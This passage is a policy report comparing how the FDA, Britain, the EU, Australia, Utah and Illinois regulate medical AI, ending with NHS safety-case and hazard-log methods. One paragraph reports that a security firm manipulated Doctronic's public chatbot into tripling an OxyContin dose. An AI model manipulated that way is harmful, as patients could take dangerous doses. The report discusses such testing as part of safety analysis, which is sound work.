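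The FDA has cleared at least one product that contains a large language model, although The Medical Futurist counted none in September 2026. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which received 510(k) clearance in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation, but a fixed protocol governs the medical decisions, under a clinician's supervision.

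In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on 26 questions in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. It leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The paper places each function of a product on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts. It may give information without pointing to a particular action, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz compares the grid to the standard assessment of device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, independence corresponds to probability, because errors are more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees the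 software.

The first five rows below are the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them. The last two are products from earlier in the evidence, placed on the same grid.

| Function | How independently it acts | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Directs action | Limited |
| Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care | Directs action | Severe |
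| Advising how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin | Directs action | Severe |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Less severe than for stroke |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Severe |
| AI Consult warning a clinician of a possible mistake | Directs action | Moderate to severe, but the clinician can reject the advice |
| A chatbot like ChatGPT Health assessing a patient's symptoms | Informs at first, but often directs action | Severe, and the patient may not recognise an error |

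Even if AI Consult and the chatbot gave identical advice about a severe headache, the chatbot would probably rank as riskier. The FDA suggests that software for patients may belong higher on the grid because, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains, people without medical training are less able to spot mistakes. A company could not lower its product's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to a clear instruction. The agency would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end with advice to stay at home.

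*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, finds that the FDA's paper does not explain which software counts as a device, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

The grid also measures only risk. A symptom chatbot has the same position on it whether users live near a hospital or hours away, even though a lack of alternatives is a reason to accept more risk under the benefit-risk guidance. If the FDA uses the grid alone to decide how much evidence to require, the resulting delays could be worst for people with the fewest alternatives.

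### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA is considering an approach to generative AI similar to the way doctors are trained and assessed. Medical students are not tested on every possible patient. They take examinations, then treat patients under supervision, and face further checks during their careers as doctors. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, from the trade publication RAPS, reports that the agency cites two studies that call the technology "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current rules and propose this approach instead.

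The software would first take a series of automated tests, which the paper calls benchmarking. It proposes ten areas, from which the FDA would select according to the product:

- Three concern safety. The software should recognise emergencies, stay within its intended use even if a user tries to manipulate it, and admit when it is unsure.
- Four concern clinical skill, namely medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses and other quantities, and communicating clearly.
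- Two concern consistency, both when a user rewords a question and between groups of patients, such as people with different accents.
- One is for agents, which must notice when a tool fails and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

Excessive caution, such as sending everyone to the emergency department, would also count as a failure.

The company would have to test the finished product, not just the foundation model inside it. That is sensible, since Bean and colleagues found that models did much better on their own than when ordinary people used them. The comparison with doctors is also weakest here, because a model can pass an examination without the skills the examination does not test. A doctor who passes has usually spent years talking to patients as well, so the result is some evidence of those skills.

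The FDA therefore proposes a second stage, clinical confirmation, and describes five methods. The riskier the product, the more demanding the method.

| Method | How it works | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software answers questions from past patients | How people respond to its answers |
| Shadow deployment | The software runs during real care, but its output is hidden from the people giving it | Whether clinicians would use its advice well |
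| Standardised patients | Trained actors describe an illness to the software | How people who are really ill describe their symptoms |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its answers in real cases | Whether patients' health improves |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients while the software is in use, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

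In Kenya, clinicians often failed to act on AI Consult's good advice. A shadow deployment could have shown that the advice was good, but it would have missed this problem. The FDA suggests that some products would not need a prospective study. Skipping one is reasonable for advice about poison ivy but risky for software whose value depends on changing what clinicians do.

Regulators also need a standard to compare the software with. For questions with no single right answer, the paper suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician in practice. Neither standard compares the software with the care the patient would otherwise get, and some chatbot users would otherwise get none. Digital Health Insights points out that it is difficult to decide how many errors to allow software, because human clinicians don't face a strict limit on mistakes either.

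### Foundation models that change

Many medical companies will build products on a model that another company owns. If OpenAI or Google updates the model, a product can change without its maker doing anything. A predetermined plan may not help, because the maker did not choose the change and may not know about it. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the product.

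The paper suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file describing the model's structure, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and how the developer will announce updates. Companies could then refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its confidential details. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the model developer to a company that makes gel capsules for drugs. The capsule maker may not want to share its recipe with the drug maker, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule.

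The FDA would not authorise the model itself for any medical use, and each company would still have to test its own product. The agency concedes that developers have limited incentive to disclose. A developer that sells a model to millions of businesses may not want to do the extra work for a few medical customers, unless those customers choose a rival that has filed.

### Less evidence before sale and more afterwards

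The question most directly relevant to delay is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after release. The agency had earlier considered how much uncertainty to accept in premarket decisions about devices in general, in a notice in the Federal Register (2018).

Innolitics, a consultancy that builds medical software and prepares FDA applications, strongly favours replacing premarket study with monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has no income yet. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy has proposed running tests every night to catch unannounced changes to the underlying model. It would earn money from building such systems, but its argument about changing software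 is sound.

The chatbot in the earlier example gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, so a premarket test of 3,000 conversations would probably find no failures. To be 95% sure that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 test conversations without a failure.

Monitoring may also be slow to catch rare dangerous advice. The FDA suggests, among other things, that independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 contained dangerous advice, clinicians reading 1,000 a week would find a case about every ten weeks. In ten weeks, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would have given dangerous advice about 7,000 times.

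The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. Suppose one checks every conversation, catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones. Clinicians who read 1,000 of the flagged conversations would find about nine dangerous ones, whereas reading at random would turn up one every ten weeks. This would make monitoring far more useful, unless the checking system shares the chatbot's blind spots, as it may well do if both run on the same foundation model.

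Someone also has to act on the results of the monitoring. Lenz thinks the FDA could adopt the premarket ideas within its existing processes but may need new legal powers for the postmarket ones. If the agency accepted weaker evidence before sale and then could not enforce the monitoring, patients would bear more risk for little benefit.

### Responses in autumn 2026

The consultation closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the respondents.

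Business groups use the argument about delay most. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules, whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead. The Chamber represents device makers and developers of foundation models, among others. It supports the grid in principle but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two reviewers might otherwise place the same product differently. It also fears that a small change in a product's position could greatly change the requirements, leading companies to design products to stay just inside a boundary instead of making them safer.

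The Chamber does not want the FDA to presume that software is riskier because patients use it. A tool that collects questions for a patient's next appointment is less dangerous than one that tells the patient to change a dose immediately, and a good grid would separate the two. But the experiment by Bean and colleagues supports the FDA's concern about products that direct patients to act, because participants who used a chatbot did no better at choosing what to do than those without one.

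The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability, and would rather test each task separately. The two approaches may be more alike than they sound, since Lenz regards the FDA's two stages as essentially the testing that device makers already do. Lenz complains that the paper never explains how a company should decide what its software must achieve, which the company needs to know before setting a pass mark.

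Health care providers are more concerned with who is responsible when something goes wrong. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. A small clinic cannot test a large language model, but some of the responsibility has to stay with providers because a company cannot see whether a clinic has trained its staff or given them time to check the model's answers. In a statement on generative AI, the American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation.

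In an FDA consultation on how AI devices perform after sale, patients wanted stronger monitoring and stricter reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. Doctors and companies also disagreed about how the FDA should regulate generative AI. The device lobby AdvaMed thought the agency's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

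Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job. The FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors, so the more closely the agency's tests resemble those for a medical licence, the easier it is to argue that the agency is regulating the practice of medicine.

The FDA uses both arguments. Its news release presents the paper as part of the Trump administration's effort to get new medical products to market faster, and quotes Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, on the need to protect patients. At a conference in Boston in October, American and British regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

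Covington thinks formal policy could still be months or years away. Until then, the FDA will probably make policy through decisions about individual products. It did so with predetermined change plans, which it first accepted in 2020, before Congress authorised them in 2022.

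## How Britain, the European Union and other governments set the balance

Regulators outside the United States, like the FDA, face the problem that a product may be able to help patients before anyone can prove that it does. Britain plans to let some products into hospitals under supervision while the evidence accumulates. The European Union (EU) requires more checks before sale, and is debating whether one set of checks would do instead of two. Australia is deciding how far medical device law applies to general chatbots. Two American states have taken opposite approaches to software that does part of a clinician's job.

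### Britain's learner plates

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's drug and device regulator, set up an independent advisory commission in September 2025. Alastair Denniston, a hospital eye doctor, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, a family doctor and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, was deputy chair. A year later the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published 44 recommendations. According to its foreword, the system should bring in safe and effective technologies "whilst keeping out those that are unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready".

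The National Commission thinks Britain's present rules are too loose for some products and too rigid for others. The maker of a device in Class I, the lowest risk class, can declare for itself that the device meets the rules. Many AI products are on sale in this class, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, so the regulator knows little about their risks or benefits. Models in higher-risk products need regular updates to stay accurate, but the law was written for products that stay the same, and it makes updating slow.

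The best-known recommendation is staged authorisation, which the National Commission compares to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe and effective in practice. The release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* promises patients "world-first access to promising new models" as a result.

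HTN reports that early use would be limited to health care providers that can demonstrate "AI readiness", meaning that they have the staff, risk controls and management to use the software safely. This protects the first patients, but it also means that the first benefits would probably go to people near well-run hospitals, and that the evidence would come from those hospitals too. A model that does well where specialists watch it closely may do worse in a short-staffed clinic, so the MHRA would need to widen access in steps and keep checking how well it works.

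The diagnostic tool from the discussion of early and late approval had a 70% chance of saving 50 lives a year and a 30% chance of causing 80 deaths a year. Suppose a staged authorisation limits it to a tenth of patients for the first year, and everyone gets it after that unless the supervisors have found harm. Compared with releasing it to everyone and monitoring from the start, this would save about ten fewer lives on average in the first year, because the tool's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Over five years, staging would save more lives only if close supervision raised the chance of catching a harmful version by more than about ten percentage points, for example from 70% to over 80%.

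Supervision could well do that, since clinicians in a small programme can check every answer the software gives. But harm that shows up only in totals is harder to detect in a small programme. Among a tenth of the patients, the harmful version would cause only eight extra deaths in the first year, and nobody would notice them without looking at individual cases.

### Monitoring, public information and fines

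The other recommendations concern products already in use. The National Commission wants continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in service. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who chaired its technology group, said regulators cannot "rely on a single point of approval and assume the job is done". Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in the NHS, said that performance can change once a system is in routine use. His company would gain from a monitoring requirement, but one would also expect performance to change when the patients or the software change.

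The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also looked at plans, like the FDA's, for agreeing changes to a product in advance. Its *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) report that members wanted to consider building monitoring into these plans, so that each change would also produce evidence about safety. Members also asked whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology instead of a single product.

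The public should be able to look up the safety record of a particular AI device, including incidents. This would make failures easier to see, though raw counts can mislead. A product with five incident reports from 10,000 patients has ten times the rate of one with 50 reports from a million. The counts also depend on people reporting incidents, and some health professionals do not know that Britain's Yellow Card scheme, best known for collecting reports of side effects from medicines, already covers AI devices.

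The National Commission proposes stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules. The Commission also wants manufacturers and hospitals to share responsibility, with contracts that set out which risks each has to control, so that front-line staff do not end up responsible for problems they cannot fix. It says patients should have a way to get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

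The MHRA has confirmed that ambient scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest billing-style codes for a clinician to review, so the rules for medical devices would not apply to them. It still advises hospitals to think carefully about how they use them.

### What the National Commission heard

More than 12,000 people contributed to the National Commission's work. The most detailed figures come from a six-week call for evidence that drew 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals. HTN reports that 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. In addition, 65% wanted more done about monitoring after sale.

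The groups behind the 73% disagree about what is wrong, so the figure does not show a shared demand for stricter rules. In its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), the MHRA also asked how the framework affects innovation.

| Group | Framework is somewhat or too loose | Framework is somewhat or too restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and the public | 77% | not given |
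| Health professionals | 52% | 37% |
| Health care providers | 38% | 48% |
| Industry | not given | 65% |

Most people in every group, including industry, thought the safety standards fell short. Most industry respondents also found the framework restrictive, presumably because rules can be slow and expensive without being good at catching faults. More hospitals, which have to buy and install the products, found the rules restrictive than loose, while the professionals who work there more often found them loose.

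The percentages do not represent the British public, because people who answer a government consultation tend to have strong views or a commercial interest. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare therefore also commissioned small discussion groups. One set of workshops brought together 26 people: young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities. They accepted the need for innovation but consistently put safety first. They were more comfortable with administrative software than with software that influences diagnosis or treatment. People with learning disabilities wanted much stronger proof of safety before AI was used in high-stakes decisions. Carers were more interested in practical safeguards, such as a way to stop a system that was going wrong, and disagreed about how much speed to give up for reassurance.

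None of these groups had to weigh a delay against the deaths it might cause, at least in the questions the National Commission published. Someone who says safety comes before speed may be thinking only of the harm a bad product does, and might answer differently if a relative were waiting for a good one.

Responses about liability were more uniform. In each group, between 77% and 88% thought the law on who is liable when AI causes harm was insufficient or had gaps, but they disagreed on whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the clinician should pay.

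### The government's response

On October 6, 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations, but MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) commits it only to "exploring" staged authorisation. The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation in 2027 on which products count as devices and how to classify them. A timetable for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027. British patients therefore cannot yet get any AI device through a learner stage, and nobody has said how long the stage would last, how many patients it could include or what evidence would end it.

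One part, the AI Airlock, has started. It is a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators test real products together to work out how the rules should apply. Its third phase is about monitoring devices after sale, and the MHRA planned to choose the first companies in November.

James Frith, the health innovation minister, wants all patients to benefit from AI but says "innovation must never come at the expense of patient safety". Taken literally, that would rule out staged authorisation, since a learner stage exposes some patients to a product that might harm them. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, goes further and calls the choice between regulating AI and innovating with it a "false dichotomy", because people will not adopt technology they do not trust. That is a good argument for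 having a trusted regulator, but it does not help the regulator decide whether a particular product should wait another six months.

Jennifer Dixon runs the Health Foundation, the charity that did some of the research. She thinks the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI on the scale needed. If it does not, a learner stage could become an ordinary, unsupervised release.

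### Two European laws for one product

The British plan covers Great Britain, while medical devices in Northern Ireland follow EU rules. Those rules include the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which treats software more strictly than Britain does. Software whose output clinicians use to diagnose or treat patients is at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible damage. From Class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body and cannot simply declare that its product complies. A notified body is an independent organisation, usually a private company, that a national government has approved to inspect devices.

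The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of rules. An AI system is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment. Medical device law is one of these laws, and it requires a notified body to certify a program that detects strokes on scans, so the program is automatically high-risk. A separate part of the Act classes software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk too.

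Much of what the Act asks of high-risk systems resembles device law, which already requires risk management, technical documents, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. The Act is more specific about AI:

- The data used to train and test the system must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it will be used on.
- The system must keep automatic logs, so that investigators can reconstruct what it did.
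- Its design must let people oversee it and override it, and must help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.
- Hospitals have duties too. They must give oversight to trained staff and keep the logs for at least six months.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To limit duplication, the Act lets a company keep one set of documents and go through one assessment, in which the notified body checks compliance with both laws.

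MedTech Europe, which published the estimate of 400,000 lives saved a year, has argued that this is still too much. It says that device law already makes AI safe and that a second law adds cost and conflicting interpretations. Notified bodies are also a bottleneck, and they need staff who understand AI before they can assess it. The access argument is that patients wait longer when companies have to prove the same thing twice.

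Those who want to keep the Act's requirements answer that device law is not equivalent. It does not mention training data that leave out some groups of patients, and a product can pass a clinical study in one population and fail in another. A notified body may ask about such gaps anyway, but the Act requires it to. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, said the European Commission's wider plan to loosen digital rules would mainly benefit large technology companies.

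In the earlier example of ten new products, the nine good ones together save 1,800 lives a year, and the faulty one causes 900 deaths before doctors trace them to it. If the second law delays every product by two months, the good products save 300 fewer lives. The law is then worth having only if it raises the chance of catching the faulty product by more than 33 percentage points over device law alone. If the delay is only two weeks, an improvement of about eight percentage points is enough. The case for the second law therefore depends on how long it delays products and how much it improves detection, and neither side has measured either.

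### The European position in December 2026

The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI inside regulated products were due to apply from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new date of August 2, 2028. Under either date, a company selling an AI device in December 2026 must comply with device law but not yet with the AI Act's high-risk rules.

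Some of the Act already applies. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build products on them. This requirement covers medical products without a special rule, and is close to what the FDA suggests developers might do voluntarily.

Separately from the delay, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove the overlap by moving medical devices to a different list in the AI Act. The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to devices directly, but the Commission could write some of them into device law later. The proposal needs approval from the Parliament and the member states. The May agreement made a similar change for industrial machinery but left medical devices on their current list.

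Postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems may discourage updates. A system already on sale when the rules start is exempt until its maker significantly changes its design, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore avoid the rules by launching before the deadline and leaving the design unchanged. This helps early access, but it gives companies a reason to put off improvements that would make an old model more accurate.

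### Australia and the general chatbot

In British, EU and Australian law, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for, so asking a chatbot about a headache does not make it one. However, Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), says a general chatbot with a medical purpose may be a medical device even if its developer built it for other uses too.

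The TGA can infer that purpose from a product's labels, instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI, for instance, says its health feature is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement helps a developer's case, but it may not be enough if the advertising invites people to find out what is wrong with them.

A developer can then accept that the product is a device, gather clinical evidence, enter the product in the national register and report harm to the TGA. Or it can keep the product outside the definition by dropping the medical claims and making the chatbot give general information instead of a diagnosis.

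The first option is demanding. Australian law puts software in a higher class if it gives its conclusion directly to a patient. A program that diagnoses a disease that can kill without urgent treatment is in Class III, the highest for software, if the diagnosis goes to the patient, and in Class IIb if it goes to a health professional. The difference makes sense given how badly ordinary people did with chatbots in the study by Bean and colleagues. But it means companies face the heaviest requirements for software used by the people least likely to have a doctor.

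Most developers of general chatbots would presumably choose the second option, because health is a small part of their business. People in remote parts of Australia would then get vaguer answers, which would protect them from confident mistakes but also deprive them of correct warnings. Chatbots are also hard to restrict reliably. If one still offers a diagnosis when someone rewords the question, the restriction doesn't provide the intended safety, and the developer still lacks the evidence that the first option would have required.

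### Utah's prescription renewals

American states license doctors and therapists, so they can decide how much of a professional's work software may do. Utah's AI policy office can suspend some state rules for a company that agrees to be supervised. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

The program covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, and it excludes opioid painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The AI asks about symptoms and side effects, then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI may handle that class alone. Doctronic also had to take out malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions.

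This is staged authorisation of the kind Britain is still exploring, with a set threshold of 250 renewals, which is rather small. If doctors find no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1.2%. Drugs also differ within a class, and the patients at greatest risk, such as those whose kidneys have begun to fail since their last blood test, may be too rare to appear among the first 250.

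Utah also compares well because renewing a prescription is an easier decision than making a new diagnosis, and someone who cannot get an appointment may stop taking their blood pressure tablets, which is itself dangerous. Doctronic has reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is encouraging, but the cases were not renewals, and the figure measures agreement with doctors rather than patients' health afterwards.

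The security company Mindgard, working outside the trial, reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin. The same trick could not have produced a prescription in the Utah program, which does not renew opioids. The limit on which drugs the AI may handle gave protection that did not depend on how well the AI behaved. Reviewing ordinary renewals would not have revealed the weakness, because ordinary patients do not try to trick the software.

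### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

Illinois made the opposite choice for mental health. Its 2025 law bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or talking to clients as a therapist, and requires a professional to review any treatment plan that AI drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Mario Treto, who heads the state's licensing department, said people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals and not computer programs".

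The Illinois law seems to have worked on companies that describe their products as therapy. Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, stopped serving users in the state, and its maker complained that the law had shut out a purpose-built product while leaving general chatbots alone. The complaint is self-interested but largely correct, because the law is much harder to apply to a company that doesn't claim to provide therapy. Someone who would have used Ash can still talk to ChatGPT about their problems.

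Whether that person is worse off depends on how good the specialised products are. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to use it or to wait. Among users with depression, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, much more than in the waiting group. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can exaggerate a treatment's benefit. The researchers also watched the conversations so they could step in if someone was in danger, which the makers of a commercial app might not do.

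The trial is good evidence that a supervised chatbot can help, but it provides no evidence that an unsupervised one is safe. Illinois law does not distinguish between them. The state could have allowed AI therapy under the trial's conditions, much as Utah allows renewals, and learned from the results.

### When the evidence is incomplete

The table compares how each system treats a product that might help patients but has not yet been shown to.

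| System | What it does | What changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Class I software now | Admits it on the maker's own declaration | A report of harm, if someone makes one |
| Britain, staged authorisation as proposed | Admits it under limits | Evidence from supervised use |
| EU, Class IIa and above | Refuses it until a notified body is satisfied, then monitors | Evidence that the company gathers before sale |
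| Australia, chatbot with a medical purpose | Refuses it until it is on the register, then monitors | Clinical evidence, or a redesign that removes the medical purpose |
| Utah, prescription renewals | Admits it under limits | Doctors' reviews of a set number of renewals |
| Illinois, AI acting as a therapist | Refuses it | A new law |

Refusing to allow a medical AI is easiest to defend when the harm would be severe and slow to appear. A therapy chatbot that makes a lonely person more isolated over several months may never make a single mistake that a reviewer could identify, so a few hundred supervised conversations would provide little evidence about its safety. A reviewer can more easily recognise a wrong prescription renewal from the patient's record, so AI renewals are a better candidate for approval with limits.

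Admitting a product under limits also produces evidence that refusing it would not, but the evidence is useful only if somebody is prepared to act on it. By the time a learner stage ends, hospitals have trained their staff, patients like the product and the company has told its investors to expect full approval, so the regulator is under pressure to grant it. If the regulator has never failed a product at this stage, it cannot show that its test works. Britain could reduce the pressure by setting the pass mark before the first patient uses the product, and by making permission expire unless the company meets it.

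## Safety cases for medical AI

A pass mark protects patients only if the test covers the failures that would hurt them. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power look for such failures in advance by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For a medical product, the people writing the safety case list the ways the product could injure a patient, estimate how severe and likely each injury is, add controls, judge the remaining risk, and record the reasons for their conclusions.

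Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft its discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. One draft leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. A few weeks later the doctor, who has no other record of the allergy, prescribes penicillin for a chest infection.

### One standard for devices and two for the NHS

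ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. It separates a hazard (a missing penicillin allergy) from the hazardous situation it leads to (a GP about to prescribe penicillin) and the harm (a severe allergic reaction). Makers have to identify all three, estimate the risk, choose controls, check that they work, and judge the remaining risk. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) points out that this work continues after the product goes on sale, because complaints and software changes can alter that judgment.

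The standard ranks safer design first among risk controls, followed by protective measures such as alarms, and then warnings and training. It leaves each maker to decide how much risk is acceptable. If a risk is still too high after the maker has applied every practicable control, the maker may still argue that the medical benefit outweighs it.

The NHS in England has two of its own standards for health IT, DCB0129 for the companies that make a system and DCB0160 for the hospitals and clinics that use it. Both cover only harm to patients, whereas ISO 14971 also covers harm to users. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that a device maker can keep its ISO 14971 file private as long as it discloses the remaining risks, but must give the hospital its safety case report under DCB0129. The report lists any controls the maker has left to the hospital, such as training. The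 hospital then assesses the risks on its own wards.

Like the scribes that the MHRA leaves outside device law, the discharge tool would probably not count as a medical device, but it would still be a health IT system. The two NHS safety cases may be the only formal safety check on such software before doctors use it on patients.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018. This is a weaker duty than compliance, although Shahidipour calls DCB0160 mandatory. Parliament has since changed the law so that future versions can require compliance from IT companies as well as health bodies.

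### The hazard log

Makers and hospitals record each hazard in a hazard log. PRSB, which writes standards for British health records, has one for discharge summaries, though it covers the headings in the letters and not AI. Its *Transfers of Care (Discharge Summaries and Outpatient Letter Standards) Clinical Safety Report* (2017) lists 35 hazards, including missing critical data and blank fields that could mean either "none" or "nobody asked". The log below uses roughly the same fields, with entries for the invented tool.

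| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The discharge summary omits a drug allergy |
| Causes | The model drops the allergy from its draft, or the allergy appears only in free-text notes and the model overlooks it |
| Possible harm | The GP prescribes the drug and the patient has a severe, possibly fatal, reaction |
| Initial rating | Major consequence, high likelihood, score 4 |
| Assumptions | One patient in ten has a drug allergy, and some GPs have no other record of it |
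| Controls | Ordinary software copies the record's allergy field into the summary. Nobody can send the summary while that field is blank. A doctor compares the draft with the notes and signs it |
| Revised rating | Major consequence, very low likelihood, score 2 |
| Actions and approvals | The hospital trains its doctors, and a clinical safety officer (a clinician responsible for the safety case) signs the entry |

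The scores combine likelihood with consequence, using a grid in the NHS's *Core Information Standard*. One death counts as "major" and several deaths as "catastrophic".

| Likelihood | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5 | 5 |
| High | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 2 | 3 |

A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable. A 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical, and a 2 is tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth. The NHS's *111 Referral Standard* advises suppliers and hospitals to aim for 2 or lower. For a hazard that could kill one patient, they would need to show that its likelihood is very low, which the NHS defines as "negligible or nearly negligible".

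Some illustrative figures show how the tool's score could fall from 4 to 2. The hospital discharges 40,000 patients a year, of whom 4,000 have a drug allergy. Without controls, the model omits the allergy from 2% of their summaries, or 80 a year. A GP then prescribes the drug in one case in 20, and one in ten of those patients has a severe reaction, which makes two severe reactions in five years.

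Nine in ten allergies are listed in the patient record's allergy field. If that field is copied directly into the summary, the model can omit only the allergies that staff mentioned in free text. It omits eight of those a year, and the doctor who signs the summary may notice that one is missing.

| Controls | Summaries a year missing an allergy | Severe reactions expected in five years | Chance of at least one | Likelihood | Score |
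|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2 | 86% | High | 4 |
| Copied allergy field | 8 | 0.2 | 18% | Low | 3 |
| Copied field, and doctors catch 90% of the rest | 0.8 | 0.02 | 2% | Very low | 2 |
| Copied field, and doctors catch 50% of the rest | 4 | 0.1 | 10% | Low | 3 |

Copying the allergy field removes most of the danger, but the tool reaches a score of 2 only if doctors catch nearly everything the software misses.

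The score also depends on how many patients and how long a period the likelihood covers, which the grid does not specify. The table uses the chance of a severe reaction anywhere in the hospital over five years. For a single discharge, the chance is about 1 in 100,000 even without controls. A team that scored the risk per patient could call that negligible, enter a 2 and add no controls. A hazard log should therefore state the number of patients and the period that each likelihood refers to.

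Much of PRSB's risk scoring is left to judgment. It gave missing critical data a remaining risk of 2 after controls such as clearer headings, standard phrases like "no known allergies" and training. PRSB concedes in the same report that nobody had done clinical safety testing.

Controls can create hazards too. If a nurse has noted a rash after penicillin but the allergy field still reads "no known allergies", the software will copy that error into the summary. If a GP's software receives the allergy under a diagnosis code, it will not warn the GP when they prescribe. PRSB gave that hazard an initial score of 5, the highest on the grid.

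### Claims, arguments and evidence

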